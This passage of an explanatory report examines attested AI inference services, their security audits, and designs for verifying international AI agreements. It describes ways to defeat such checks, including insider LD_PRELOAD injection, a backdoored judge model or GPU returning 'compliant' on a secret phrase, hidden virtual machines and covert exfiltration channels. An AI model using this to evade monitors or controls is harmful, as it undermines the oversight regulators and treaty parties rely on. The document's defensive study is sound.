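In Google's service, the phone relies more on the company. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that Gemini models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, while AMD TEEs protect the servers that handle the requests. Google compares each server's attestation with internal reference values and gives a secret key only to servers that pass. The phone then checks that the server can use this key. Google publishes hashes of the server programs in a ledger before the programs handle any traffic. So far, it has only announced plans to let outside experts inspect the attestations.

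### Protecting one user from altered software

A company could run unaltered software for almost everyone and send one journalist's messages to a server running an altered program. Spot checks by other users would never reveal this. With a public log, the company must either register the altered program, where researchers can find it, or present a measurement that the journalist's phone will reject.

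The relay makes it harder to pick out the journalist, because an insider would have to recognise them from the text alone. Suppose the insider controls one of 1,000 servers and the system spreads requests among them at random. If the journalist sends 300 requests a month, the chance that at least one reaches that server is $1-0.999^{300}$, or about 26%. To be reasonably sure of reading one person's messages, the insider would have to compromise much of the system, which is harder to hide.

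Small details can easily undo such anonymity. Meta's servers originally supplied the keys that phones use to encrypt and authorise requests, so an insider could have given one person a unique key and recognised it later. Phones now get these keys from Fastly. Hess and colleagues also warn that a model could be trained to write unusually long answers whenever a message contains certain words. Someone watching the encrypted traffic could then spot those users by the length of the replies. Meta has not fixed this problem because it considers the attack difficult and the leak small.

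A regulator with a single checker needs this protection less, because it can refuse every measurement except the agreed one. The protection would become important if a lab ran sealed misuse checks on millions of customers and could secretly apply a different rule to one of them.

### Twenty-eight findings

Six Trail of Bits consultants examined WhatsApp's system in February 2025, before its launch, with full access to the source code. They assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the servers. The review took 12 engineer-weeks, and the consultants later spent five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes:

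| Result | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity | For information only | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or that the servers kept them afterwards. But the eight serious findings would have given an insider several ways around the protection:

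| Weakness | What an insider could have done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file outside the measurement | Run their own program inside the virtual machine | Fixed |
| Hardware tables outside the measurement | Read or change the machine's memory at start-up | Fixed |
| No fresh random number in the attestation | Reuse an old attestation with stolen keys | Fixed |
| No comparison of the firmware version with AMD's certificate | Pass off vulnerable firmware as up to date | Fixed |
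| No distinction between the main log and test logs | Register altered software in a log that nobody watches | Fixed |
| No check of the GPU's attestation | Use a GPU without protection | Fixed |
| No link between the attestation and Meta's own machines | Use a key extracted from some other AMD processor | Partly fixed |
| No reproducible builds | Hide a back door in a published image | Partly fixed |

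Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) opens by stating that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, which is a slight overstatement given the last two rows. For the first of these, Meta now records each processor's identity when it first sees the machine and publishes a hash of the processor's certificate in Cloudflare's log. This lets Meta notice a later substitution, but it doesn't prove that nobody extracted the processor's key beforehand.

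Meta's attestations originally lacked a random number from the phone, so an attacker who once stole a server's connection keys could have kept the matching attestation and set up a fake server anywhere. Phones would have accepted the old attestation indefinitely. Meta's servers now include such a number in every attestation, and it serves the same purpose as the regulator's nonce in the checker.

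Meta also hired NCC Group, another security company, to audit the summarisation service. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that the audit took 115 person-days. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, NCC Group reported 21 issues, which brings the total for the two audits to 49, though the two companies may have found some of the same ones.

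### Settings that escaped the measurement

Two of the serious findings are real examples of incomplete measurement. In one, WhatsApp's virtual machine read settings at startup from a disk image that the host supplied and the launch measurement did not cover. One file on the image set environment variables. An engineer could have added the variable LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load chosen code into a program as it starts, and stored malicious code on the same disk under a name that made it look like a transparency proof. The code would have run with full administrator rights and could have copied messages into the server's logs, while phones still received a valid attestation.

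Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters and no unusual symbols. The file is still outside the measurement, so this protection depends on the filter having no mistakes.

The other gap was in the tables that tell an operating system what hardware it has. These tables can contain small programs. Hess and colleagues added an entry for a device that didn't exist, and its start-up routine wrote a value they had chosen into the virtual machine's memory. Neither change affected the measurement. Meta has since installed a new bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The new bootloader compares the tables with a hash that the measurement covers.

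Two findings that the auditors rated low severity would be far more serious in a rule-checker. WhatsApp's virtual machines compared the model's weights and prompts with the log at start-up. When the auditors altered one of these files, the comparison failed and printed an error message, but the service started anyway. Meta fixed this bug, which in the lab's checker would have let a more lenient judge model run behind a valid attestation. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, or deliberately feeding a system bad inputs and broken parts, and believes it would have caught many of the 28 issues.

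The other flaw concerns the way Meta hashes a folder of weights or prompts. It hashes each file's contents, puts the results in alphabetical order of the file names, and hashes them together. The names themselves are not part of the hash. Suppose the lab's checker used this method for its rules:

| Folder | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by both sides | rule_current: strict rule | rule_draft: lenient rule |
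| Loaded by the lab | archive: strict rule | rule_current: lenient rule |

Both folders have the hash $H(H(\text{strict}) \,\|\, H(\text{lenient}))$, but the checker would apply the strict rule in one case and the lenient rule in the other. Hess and colleagues list this flaw as resolved in their summary but as unresolved in their detailed results, where Meta replies that these files cannot run code. That answer may be adequate for a service that protects privacy, but it would not be for a checker, where changing the rule is enough to change the verdict. Hashing a single archive of the folder that includes the file names would solve the problem.

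### The audit of Google's service

NCC Group also audited Private AI Compute. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work between April and September 2025, including writing the public summary. The audited parts included the overall architecture, the encrypted connections, the relay and the transparency log. Google excluded the AMD-based platform and the phone apps, so the audit provides little evidence about the kind of start-up gaps that Trail of Bits found at WhatsApp.

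The most notable findings were less alarming than those for WhatsApp. Under certain conditions, someone could identify users by comparing the timing of messages at the relay. Attackers could also overload parts of the system, and the connection protocol didn't verify a complete record of its own messages. NCC Group rated the timing attack's exploitability as low, and Google argues that having many simultaneous users makes the attack hard to carry out.

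An informal observation about Google's open-source connection library resembles the silent failure at WhatsApp. One function checks that an attestation belongs to the current connection, but if it receives no successful attestation, it has nothing to check and returns success. Anderson and colleagues consider this unlikely in normal use but advise Google to make the function return a failure instead. A rule-checker likewise needs to treat every missing check as a failure.

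The auditors' main conclusion is that a single dishonest administrator should not be able to defeat the system, but Google as a whole could. A central program called Borg Prime checks the servers' attestations and issues the tokens that let them handle private data. Google could have Borg Prime approve a modified server that copies users' data. Anderson and colleagues regard this power as unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that process the data.

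This is a reasonable limit for a phone service, whose users mostly fear rogue employees and outside hackers, but a regulator checking a lab has to guard against the whole organisation. Part of the problem is that Google both operates the service and designs the chips. WhatsApp's phones check a signature from AMD and another from Cloudflare, so Meta would need help from one of them or a technical flaw to produce a false attestation. The checker's chips should therefore come from a company that is neither the lab nor one of its close partners.

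### From a hash to readable source code

A matching hash shows which file the server runs, but not what the file does. Reading a compiled program to find out is slow and unreliable, so people review the source code instead. Someone then has to establish that the reviewed code produced the measured program.

Hess and colleagues illustrate the danger with WhatsApp's bootloader. An engineer had compiled it by hand and stored it on an internal server, where another engineer could have replaced it. Suppose the replacement compared only the first 4 bytes of each 32-byte hash when it loaded the rest of the system. It would behave normally in every ordinary test, but 4 bytes have only $2^{32}$ possible values, or about 4.3 billion. An attacker who can try 10 million variants per second would therefore need about seven minutes on average to find a malicious file that passes. The altered bootloader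 would have its own entry in the public log, but probably nobody would notice the change.

There are two ways to connect the program to its source:

| | Reproducible build | Trusted builder |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Anyone compiles the source and compares the resulting hash | One service compiles the source and signs a statement that links it to the hash |
| Who has to be honest | Nobody in particular, if several people repeat the build | The builder and whoever controls its key |
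| Secret source code | Only people with access to the code can repeat the build | The builder can vouch for code that outsiders never see |
| Main difficulty | A date, a file path or a different compiler version can change the hash | An intruder in the builder can alter programs without touching the source |

Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still unusual and that developers often use a trusted builder such as GitHub Actions, a service that compiles code automatically. Meta has moved towards the trusted-builder approach. It now builds its images automatically from recorded sources and keeps a list of the open-source parts and their hashes. This makes it harder for one engineer to make a change unnoticed, but Hess and colleagues conclude that outsiders still can't verify the system from its source code alone. Google's ledger gives outsiders less information, since a hash can show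 that a program has changed but not how.

Reproducible builds are clearly better for the lab and the regulator. Each side can compile the checker on its own computer, and if the hashes match, neither has to trust the other's builder. If a component doesn't build identically, the two sides could compile it together on an offline machine that both have inspected. Neither method covers NVIDIA's closed-source software.

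### Each update needs a new decision

A security fix changes the measurement, so the verifier has to decide whether to trust the new version. Phones running WhatsApp automatically accept any version with a valid entry in Cloudflare's log. The system therefore permits what Hess and colleagues call eventual transparency, in which bad software may run for a while as long as someone is likely to discover it later. They recommend that Meta promise a maximum delay between registering a software image and publishing it. If a security fix has to stay secret for longer, an independent reviewer should examine it and report publicly.

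Cloudflare is also a single point of trust. Meta points out that two separate companies would have to cooperate to deceive users, and it plans to replace this arrangement with proofs that phones can verify directly. Several independent witnesses would help in the meantime.

An insider could also have brought back an old image with a known flaw, because WhatsApp's log entries originally never expired. Entries for virtual machine images now expire after three weeks, so an attacker could still use a flawed image for up to that long. The auditors had suggested considering a 24-hour limit.

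An audit also goes out of date when the audited software changes. To remove one weakness, Meta replaced the software that ran its language model with vLLM, an open-source engine. The auditors had already spent part of their 12 engineer-weeks on the old software. They had five engineer-days to check fixes, and could spend only part of that time on vLLM.

Eventual transparency is a poor standard for the lab's log, because nobody can retrieve leaked data. The regulator and the lab should both sign each new version of the checker before it reads any real entries. Reproducible builds make this much faster, since each side can read only the changed lines and then compile the result. If the checker needs an urgent fix, they can suspend it for a few days, whereas a phone service could hardly cut off its customers for that long.

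### Where customers can get attested inference

The three phone services are open only to users of particular apps or devices. A regulator that wanted to use a general model service as a judge would need an attestation with each answer, or at least with each connection. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock offered one, and found that none did:

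| Service | What Ansari found |
|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | Google rents out confidential virtual machines, but the model interface offers no attested execution |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon has Nitro Enclaves, but Bedrock doesn't offer them for inference |
| Anthropic | No documentation of confidential inference |
| OpenAI | No documentation of confidential inference |

Ansari published the study in September 2026, but the company documents it relies on date from 22 May, so it would miss anything launched over the summer. It also excludes Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, on the grounds that the service largely repackages OpenAI's.

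The study rates attested inference as near-term, which means companies could offer it within two to three years. Ansari attributes the delay to the companies' product decisions, since the technology already exists. The study puts signed certificates for each output five to ten years away. That seems cautious, because Cyntrisec already issues such receipts on Nitro Enclaves, though only for models that run on ordinary processors.

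Ansari also rated attested inference against 12 combinations of an attacker's role and resources. It was adequate against two, partly adequate against six and inadequate against one, and did not apply to the other three. None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a state that runs the AI system itself. These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms for readiness and agreed on five.

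The lab and the regulator can work around the missing feature without much difficulty by running an open-weight model on their own confidential virtual machine and GPU, or by renting the service from a smaller company such as Tinfoil. Using a leading closed model as the judge would be harder, because its developer would have to cooperate.

### What a rule-checker would have to add

The phone services prove how a company handles data, but not that anyone applied a rule correctly. Two of them do contain something close to a rule-checker. WhatsApp's second model checks the quality of each summary, and a safety program at Google checks for answers that break the company's policies or contain copyrighted material. Attestation can show that the servers loaded these programs, but not how often the programs make mistakes, which the lab and the regulator would have to measure separately.

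They would also have to disclose parts that the phone services keep private. WhatsApp's users can't see its prompts, so they couldn't tell whether an instruction was strict or lenient. Both the lab and the regulator need to read the rule, the prompt and the judge model's settings.

A checker also has to leave more evidence than the WhatsApp and Google services, which delete each request as soon as they answer it. That suits private messages, but it leaves nothing to rerun in a dispute. The lab can keep its own log, as long as the checker records hashes of every input and verdict and the model gives repeatable answers.

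Gloria Z suggests extending the phone services so that their attested software records how much computing each task uses and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident log. If a safety filter flagged a conversation, a second sealed system could decide what to do without showing the conversation to company staff. The services could also enforce age limits by accepting a zero-knowledge proof of age from an outside identity checker.

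Evidence about machines that never contact the checker would be the hardest to add. Power and network measurements could reveal activity that the lab has not declared. The regulator could also test whether a GPU holds the declared model by requesting, without warning, a quick calculation that uses all of the model's weights. Suppose the weights take up 60 gigabytes, and the GPU reads its own memory at 3,000 gigabytes per second but receives data from outside at only 50 gigabytes per second. A GPU that already holds the model can read it in 0.02 seconds, while one that has to fetch it needs at least 1.2 seconds. A slow answer would reveal that the GPU did not already hold the model, but the lab could still load a different model between tests, so the regulator would have to repeat them often and at unpredictable times.

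## Use between rival states: design studies and the precedent of warhead inspection

If two rival states agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check the other's data centres. The state being inspected, the prover, would hold every machine under inspection, might influence the chipmaker, and could prepare for years. Nobody has tested a sealed rule-checker at full scale under these conditions. The evidence consists of design studies from 2025 and 2026 and a much older effort to build a sealed instrument for nuclear disarmament.

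### Inspecting a warhead without seeing its design

A disarmament treaty may require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. Warheads emit gamma rays and neutrons, so a detector can recognise them, but the full measurements would also reveal design secrets. Researchers have therefore worked for about thirty years on information barriers, sealed instruments that measure the object and show only whether it passed.

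Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain why it is difficult for both sides to trust an inspection instrument. The host, who owns the warhead, has to be sure that the instrument cannot leak anything, even when it malfunctions. The inspector has to be sure that the result comes from a real measurement. Each side distrusts an instrument supplied by the other, because the host could hide a switch in it and the inspector could hide a transmitter. The inspector may also want to take the instrument apart afterwards, but by then it has handled secret data.

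Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) describes the inspector's fear that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the light turn green at will. Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s reportedly raised this concern. In an account that Lifeboat Foundation republished, the physicist Alexander Glaser recalls one of them objecting that the test proved only that the Americans had a green light and a battery.

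The instruments use one of two methods. The attribute method tests for agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The template method compares the object with a recording of a genuine warhead. Inspectors could choose that warhead at random from a missile, which helps because a sealed instrument can't verify that its reference data are genuine. The lab's log has the same problem. However, the warhead recording is itself secret, so someone has to store it safely between inspections.

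The Trilateral Initiative between Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency pursued the attribute method. American researchers built a system for it that measured six attributes. Four computers collected data from the detectors, and a fifth combined the data. A later American system used one computer running a version of Windows XP. This simplified the hardware, but both sides would have had to trust a large commercial operating system.

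The UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, was the first such project to include a state without nuclear weapons. Its first prototype detected cobalt-60, which stood in for the radioactive material of a warhead, and its second measured the ratio of two kinds of plutonium. The team used a simple processor and published the software and circuit diagrams. This let both sides examine the design, but a diagram cannot show that the chip in the instrument matches it. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that no information barrier had won wide acceptance.

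### A processor with 4,237 transistors

Their own solution was to use an old computer. The IBX II runs on an Apple IIe, whose manufacturer could hardly have planned a back door forty years ago for an instrument that nobody had yet designed. Its 6502 processor is a 1970s design with 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors.

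The IBX II records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate. It sorts them by energy into 12 groups and compares the count $M_i$ in each group with the count $T_i$ in the template:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

If a group is expected to contain 20,000 counts, chance alone typically changes the number by about 141, which adds 1 to the score. An extra 1,500 counts would add about 112, which is above the researchers' pass mark of 100.

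The team took 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, and the scores separated the two sets cleanly. The cobalt-only measurements appear to be the same ones that were averaged to make the template. This inflates the result only slightly, because each measurement contributed less than 1% of the average. A bigger limitation is that the team tested small laboratory sources, not warheads, and no government had to decide whether to trust the device with a secret.

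The 6502 could not run the lab's judge model. A model with 9 billion parameters needs about 9 trillion arithmetic operations to read a 500-token log entry. Even at one operation per clock cycle, which is faster than the chip can manage, a 1-megahertz processor would take 104 days per entry. The program in the IBX II is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for a person to read in full. The warhead researchers struggled to agree on hardware for a calculation this small, so rival states are unlikely to agree soon on a GPU with billions of transistors.

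### An adversary who can rehearse

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Cankaya describes the threat in its most severe form. He assumes that the prover and the verifier are both governments, each colluding with all of its domestic companies and each with the best hackers in the world. The prover wants to break the agreement unnoticed, and the verifier wants to steal the prover's models, code and training data. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the design as a working draft to invite corrections.

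The prover can build a copy of the whole checking system, practise attacks on it in secret, and use only those that work reliably. This puts the prover in a much stronger position than the lab that tests its approval notes on a copy of the judge model.

The prover also has a weakness. If it cheats, it has to stay hidden so that the other side keeps observing the agreement. Unlike a thief attacking a company's network, it can't simply try again after a visible failure. If each violation carried an independent 2% risk of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure over 100 violations would be about 87%. Cankaya therefore aims to make detection likely enough to deter cheating, not to make cheating impossible.

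The verifier has to be able to tell a violation from a false alarm. If the system rechecked a million tasks a day and faulty hardware made one in a million fail, even an honest state would trigger about one alarm a day, and a state that cheated could blame every violation on a fault. Cankaya proposes identifying the typical false alarms in advance and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, but leaves the details to negotiators. Those details may be the hardest part to settle, because states with something to hide and states that fear spying would both resist the more intrusive steps.

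### Open hardware and vendor keys

Gloria Z is more hopeful about TEEs than Cankaya is. In a study from a MIRI fellowship in June 2026, she argues that companies already build attested AI services because customers want privacy. A treaty inspector could use much of the same infrastructure by requesting the same attestations and reviewing the same code. Governments would then not need to persuade companies to install a separate system that earns no revenue.

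She concedes that the commercial versions fall well short of what a treaty needs. They protect against a dishonest operator who wants to cut costs, and a company gains little from making them withstand a hostile state. The physical attacks on TEEs also cannot be discounted here, because the inspected state keeps the machines in its own buildings. She thinks enough testing could fix most of the software flaws, but names two hardware problems that are harder to fix.

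One problem is that nobody outside the manufacturer can examine the chip. Giving an inspector access to the factory would not solve this, because everyone else would have to trust the inspector. She recommends open designs, which anyone can study, and cites OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as projects that produce them. Some of these designs are already in commercial products.

Even if a chip's design is open, the factory could tamper with the chip during manufacture. According to research cited by Cankaya, a factory could sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which leaves the layout intact and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), add that methods for examining a whole advanced chip may exist but would destroy it.

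Random selection would help if such an examination were reliable. Suppose the parties buy 100 chips, destroy 20 for examination and draw one of the rest for the checker. If a state had sabotaged only one chip, the chance of that chip being used would be about 1%. If it had sabotaged 50, there would be a good chance of drawing a sabotaged chip, but less than one chance in a million that all 20 examined chips were clean. The method would fail if the examination couldn't detect the sabotage.

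The other hard problem is who controls the keys, since whoever can certify a chip's key can also forge its attestations. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so China would have to believe that the US government could not compel or infiltrate any of them. Gloria Z thinks depending entirely on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable.

The parties could require attestations from two machines, one with an American chip and one with a Chinese chip. A forger would then need both chips' keys, but a flaw in either chip could expose the data. Gloria Z also mentions physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a key from accidental differences between chips. The manufacturer would not have to choose the key, although someone would still have to record which keys belong to genuine chips. Open hardware and better keys would take years, and neither would help with the GPUs already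 in use.

### Checking a data centre without a shared chip

Cankaya recommends giving up on a processor that both states trust. Each state trusts only its own computers, and the two sides compare results. The only parts that both must trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made from two strands of glass fused together, which inspectors can check under a microscope. The procedure works like this:

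1. The prover divides its data centre into groups of servers, perhaps with a few hundred GPUs each. All traffic into and out of a group passes through a monitored link.
2. A network tap, which is a small device that copies traffic, hashes everything that crosses the link. It has no software that an attacker could change.
3. The hashes go to the verifier. A splitter shows the prover the same signal, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.
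4. The prover stores the original traffic and a list of what each part was for.
5. The verifier picks hashes at random, whenever it likes, and asks for the data behind them.
6. The prover takes those data into a closed facility inside its own data centre. At least three independent sets of computers, which the prover, the verifier and a third party each trust, check the hashes, rerun the work and test it against the rules.
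7. A verdict leaves the facility only if the computers agree.

The hashes are commitments, so the prover can't change its account after it learns which data the verifier wants. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so the prover has to guess what future checks might detect.

A signal on a fibre can carry hidden information in its timing or in slight changes to the light. The prover's equipment removes any such information by converting the light into an electrical signal and back before the hashes leave the building. The verifier could suspect this equipment of altering the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the verifier's device for comparison.

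Rerunning a language model needs powerful GPUs, which neither side can fully trust. Cankaya uses a small, simple computer to control each GPU. The computer gives the GPU the inputs but withholds the answer that the prover reported, so a sabotaged GPU can't copy it and has to do the calculation.

This works well for checking a reported output, but less well for the judge model, because there is no earlier answer to compare with its verdict. A GPU with a back door could return "compliant" whenever the input contained a secret phrase. Running the judge model on three different kinds of GPU would make this kind of cheating harder. But rounding differences between GPUs can also flip a close verdict, so on 1,000,000 log entries the closed facility could find thousands of disagreements that no back door caused, and each could trigger an investigation.

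Cankaya thinks limiting secret transmissions from the server halls, for example by radio or through the power lines, to rates below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1 kilobit per second, sending out a 60-gigabyte model would take about 15 years. But the same channel could carry 125 characters of text per second, or nearly 11 million a day. The limit would therefore keep a secretly trained model in the building but might not stop people outside from using it.

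The closed facility has to meet a stricter standard because the verifier's computer processes the prover's models and customer data there, and even a few leaked bits could be valuable. The facility might be as small as three server racks, so the prover can guard it much more tightly than a whole data centre. The verifier's computer could still leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer and blocking the verdict, so the parties have to limit how many such faults they tolerate.

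### Several months or several years

Harack and colleagues propose a similar design, but theirs uses a neutral data centre that the states build, guard and inspect together. The prover sends its data there for checking, whereas Cankaya wants no confidential data to leave the prover's site, even in encrypted form. A single neutral site is easier to guard than a separate facility in every data centre, but it concentrates everyone's secrets in one place. The states would also have to decide what happens to the site if one of them leaves the agreement.

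Harack and colleagues describe producing the commitments with either the TEEs in existing chips or new devices in the network. A state could use both at once, so a rival would have to defeat two systems with different roots of trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also from 2025, proposes six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors for things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

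| | Harack and colleagues | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |
|---|---|---|
| New features inside AI chips | Several years until enough chips have them | The clearest view of what a chip does, but with severe security problems |
| Devices outside the chip | Perhaps as little as several months of focused work | Some can be added to existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
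| Methods based on people | Quick to set up, but too unreliable to carry an agreement alone | The most readily available, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Overall outlook | Rules for data centres verifiable within a few years | No date; technical layers open to circumvention until research advances |

The two studies disagree less than they may appear to in the table. The estimate of several months is for designing, building and deploying narrow devices, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge many open questions about the cost and time of using network devices at scale. They also don't think rules for computing in data centres can be verified today. They expect even five years of serious effort to bring only limited progress on verifying rules for AI-enabled weapons, because the machines move around and their owners want to keep them secret.

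The history of information barriers casts doubt on the shorter estimate. Designers had working prototypes early, but thirty years later host and inspector still could not agree to trust one. A network tap has a better chance because it only computes hashes, and each state can build its own. The closed facility, which has to run a language model on secrets from both sides, seems much more likely to take years.

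Several layers are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the six layers has a 30% chance of catching a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that a violation escapes all six is $0.7^6$, or about 12%. But the three layers that depend on people could fail together, because a government that can intimidate potential whistleblowers can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview, and can keep both groups away from foreign spies. If those three layers always fail together, the chance of escape doubles to about 24%.

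### The missing one per cent

Every check so far concerns work that the prover has declared or that crosses a monitored link. The verifier also has to know that the machines did nothing else. In the example from Gloria Z, with 10,000 GPUs at $10^{15}$ operations per second each, an undeclared 1% of the capacity would reach the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, $10^{24}$ operations, in about 116 days. Real training rarely uses a GPU's full speed. At 40% of it, the hidden run would take 289 days. The required accuracy also depends on the size of the data centre:

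| GPUs in the data centre | Undeclared share | Time to reach $10^{24}$ operations at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 1% | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 116 days |

To rule out a hidden run within a year, the verifier would have to account for all but 0.32% of the smaller data centre and all but 0.032% of the larger one. The prover could carry out the run without setting any GPUs aside, by using every GPU for an extra 14 minutes a day, so counting the machines would not reveal the run.

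Attestation cannot close this gap, because the prover can run an unmonitored virtual machine beside the approved one. The hardware isolates the two so that neither can read the other's secrets, which also prevents the approved program from detecting the other virtual machine. Both can produce a valid attestation, and the prover can withhold the unmonitored machine's attestation from the verifier.

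The design studies suggest several ways to account for the missing capacity:

| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counters inside the chip | How much work each GPU did | The verifier has to trust the chip, and the counts can leak secrets |
| Power and network measurements | Activity that doesn't fit the declared work | Small amounts disappear in normal variation |
| Rerunning declared work | Tasks that needed less computing than the prover claimed | Covers only declared work |
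| Timed questions about memory | A GPU that doesn't hold the data it should | Nobody has shown it working between servers across a network |
| Filling the memory with random data | Nothing directly, but it erases hidden work | The machines stand idle meanwhile |

Detecting hidden work from power measurements requires a very accurate prediction of how much power the declared work needs. If each GPU and its share of the equipment draws 1 kilowatt, the data centre uses 10 megawatts and the hidden 1% uses 100 kilowatts. A verifier who can predict the power needed for the declared work to within 3% has an uncertainty of 300 kilowatts, three times the power used by the hidden work. Rerunning samples of the declared work would improve the prediction and stop the prover from hiding extra work by exaggerating what its declared tasks need.

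Memory tests are another way to check for a hidden model. Cankaya notes that a server reads its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds but needs 1,000 to 2,000 to fetch data from another server. On well-tuned equipment, the timing noise is small enough to tell the two apart in principle. The verifier could therefore fill all of a server's memory with random data and ask for pieces at random. The server can answer in time only if the data are still in its own memory, which leaves no room for a hidden model.

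This wipe would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for its solid-state drives. A half-hour wipe would use up about 2% of the data centre's capacity if done daily and 0.3% if done weekly. The prover could preserve a hidden training run by first copying its progress to storage that the wipe didn't reach, so the drives must also be wiped or disconnected.

None of these methods has yet shown an error below 1% in a working data centre. The section on resource accounting in Cankaya's draft is short and refers to unpublished work by others, and Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems without a settled design. Combining methods looks more promising than using any one alone, because the prover would have to keep its power use, network traffic, memory and declared tasks consistent with one another.

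### When exact replay meets a whole fleet

Cankaya's design depends on reproducing almost everything that leaves a group of servers. If replay gives a slightly different result, the difference could be a rounding error or a hidden message. Cankaya argues that the prover can avoid this ambiguity with little overhead by recording the type of hardware, the exact weights, how the GPUs share the work, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. A program can then use this information to imitate the original GPU's arithmetic on a different machine. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but the program is not yet fast.

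The list may be too short, because tests by Qin and colleagues on two widely used inference engines found that the numbers can also change with the size of the chunks in which an engine reads a prompt and with whether it reuses earlier results. A country's data centres contain several generations of chips, and engineers constantly change the software. The prover would therefore have to record far more than for a single checker, and honest mistakes in those records would look like cheating.

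Much of the traffic on the monitored link is unrelated to a model's answers, such as engineers logging in, servers loading files, and management software sending instructions. Operating systems also divide the same message into network packets differently from one run to the next, which changes the hashes. The prover could install networking software that always divides messages the same way, or store all the traffic. A 100-gigabit-per-second link produces about 1.1 petabytes a day, or nearly 400 petabytes a year. Storing three days of traffic is manageable, but the verifier can't recheck old records with better software once the prover has deleted them.

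Training is harder to replay than inference. The GPUs in a training run exchange data constantly, so the monitored group may have to include the entire cluster, or the taps have to handle much faster internal connections. A closed facility with 100 GPUs would need at least 100 days to repeat one day of training on 10,000. The verifier could instead check short random sections of the run, but the prover would have to save the complete state of the model at the start of each.

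### Chips that nobody has declared

Taps and closed facilities can't reveal anything about a data centre that the verifier doesn't know exists. The undeclared 1% in the example is 100 GPUs, which would fit in 13 servers with eight GPUs each. A state could put them in an ordinary office building, where their power draw of about 100 kilowatts would not stand out on a satellite image.

The states would therefore need an inventory of AI chips. If one of them owned a million, the inventory would have to be accurate to 0.01% to reveal that 100 were missing. Chips also break. If 1% failed each year, the state would write off 10,000 and could falsely report 100 working chips among them. Inspectors would have to check every discarded chip against the records and collect or destroy it.

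*Verifying International Agreements on AI* avoids part of this difficulty by considering only uses of thousands of chips for several months. In two months, 2,000 chips each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second would perform about $10^{25}$ operations, ten times MIRI's strict threshold. Verification on that scale is more realistic, but a treaty with MIRI's threshold would need a method that also works at smaller scales.

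Harack and colleagues also assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They point out that the most powerful gaming GPUs are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement may have to cover those GPUs too or limit what they can do. They recommend that governments start tracking AI chips and the equipment for making them now, before any treaty exists. If a chip is sold before tracking begins, inspectors will later have to find it by other means, such as intelligence work.
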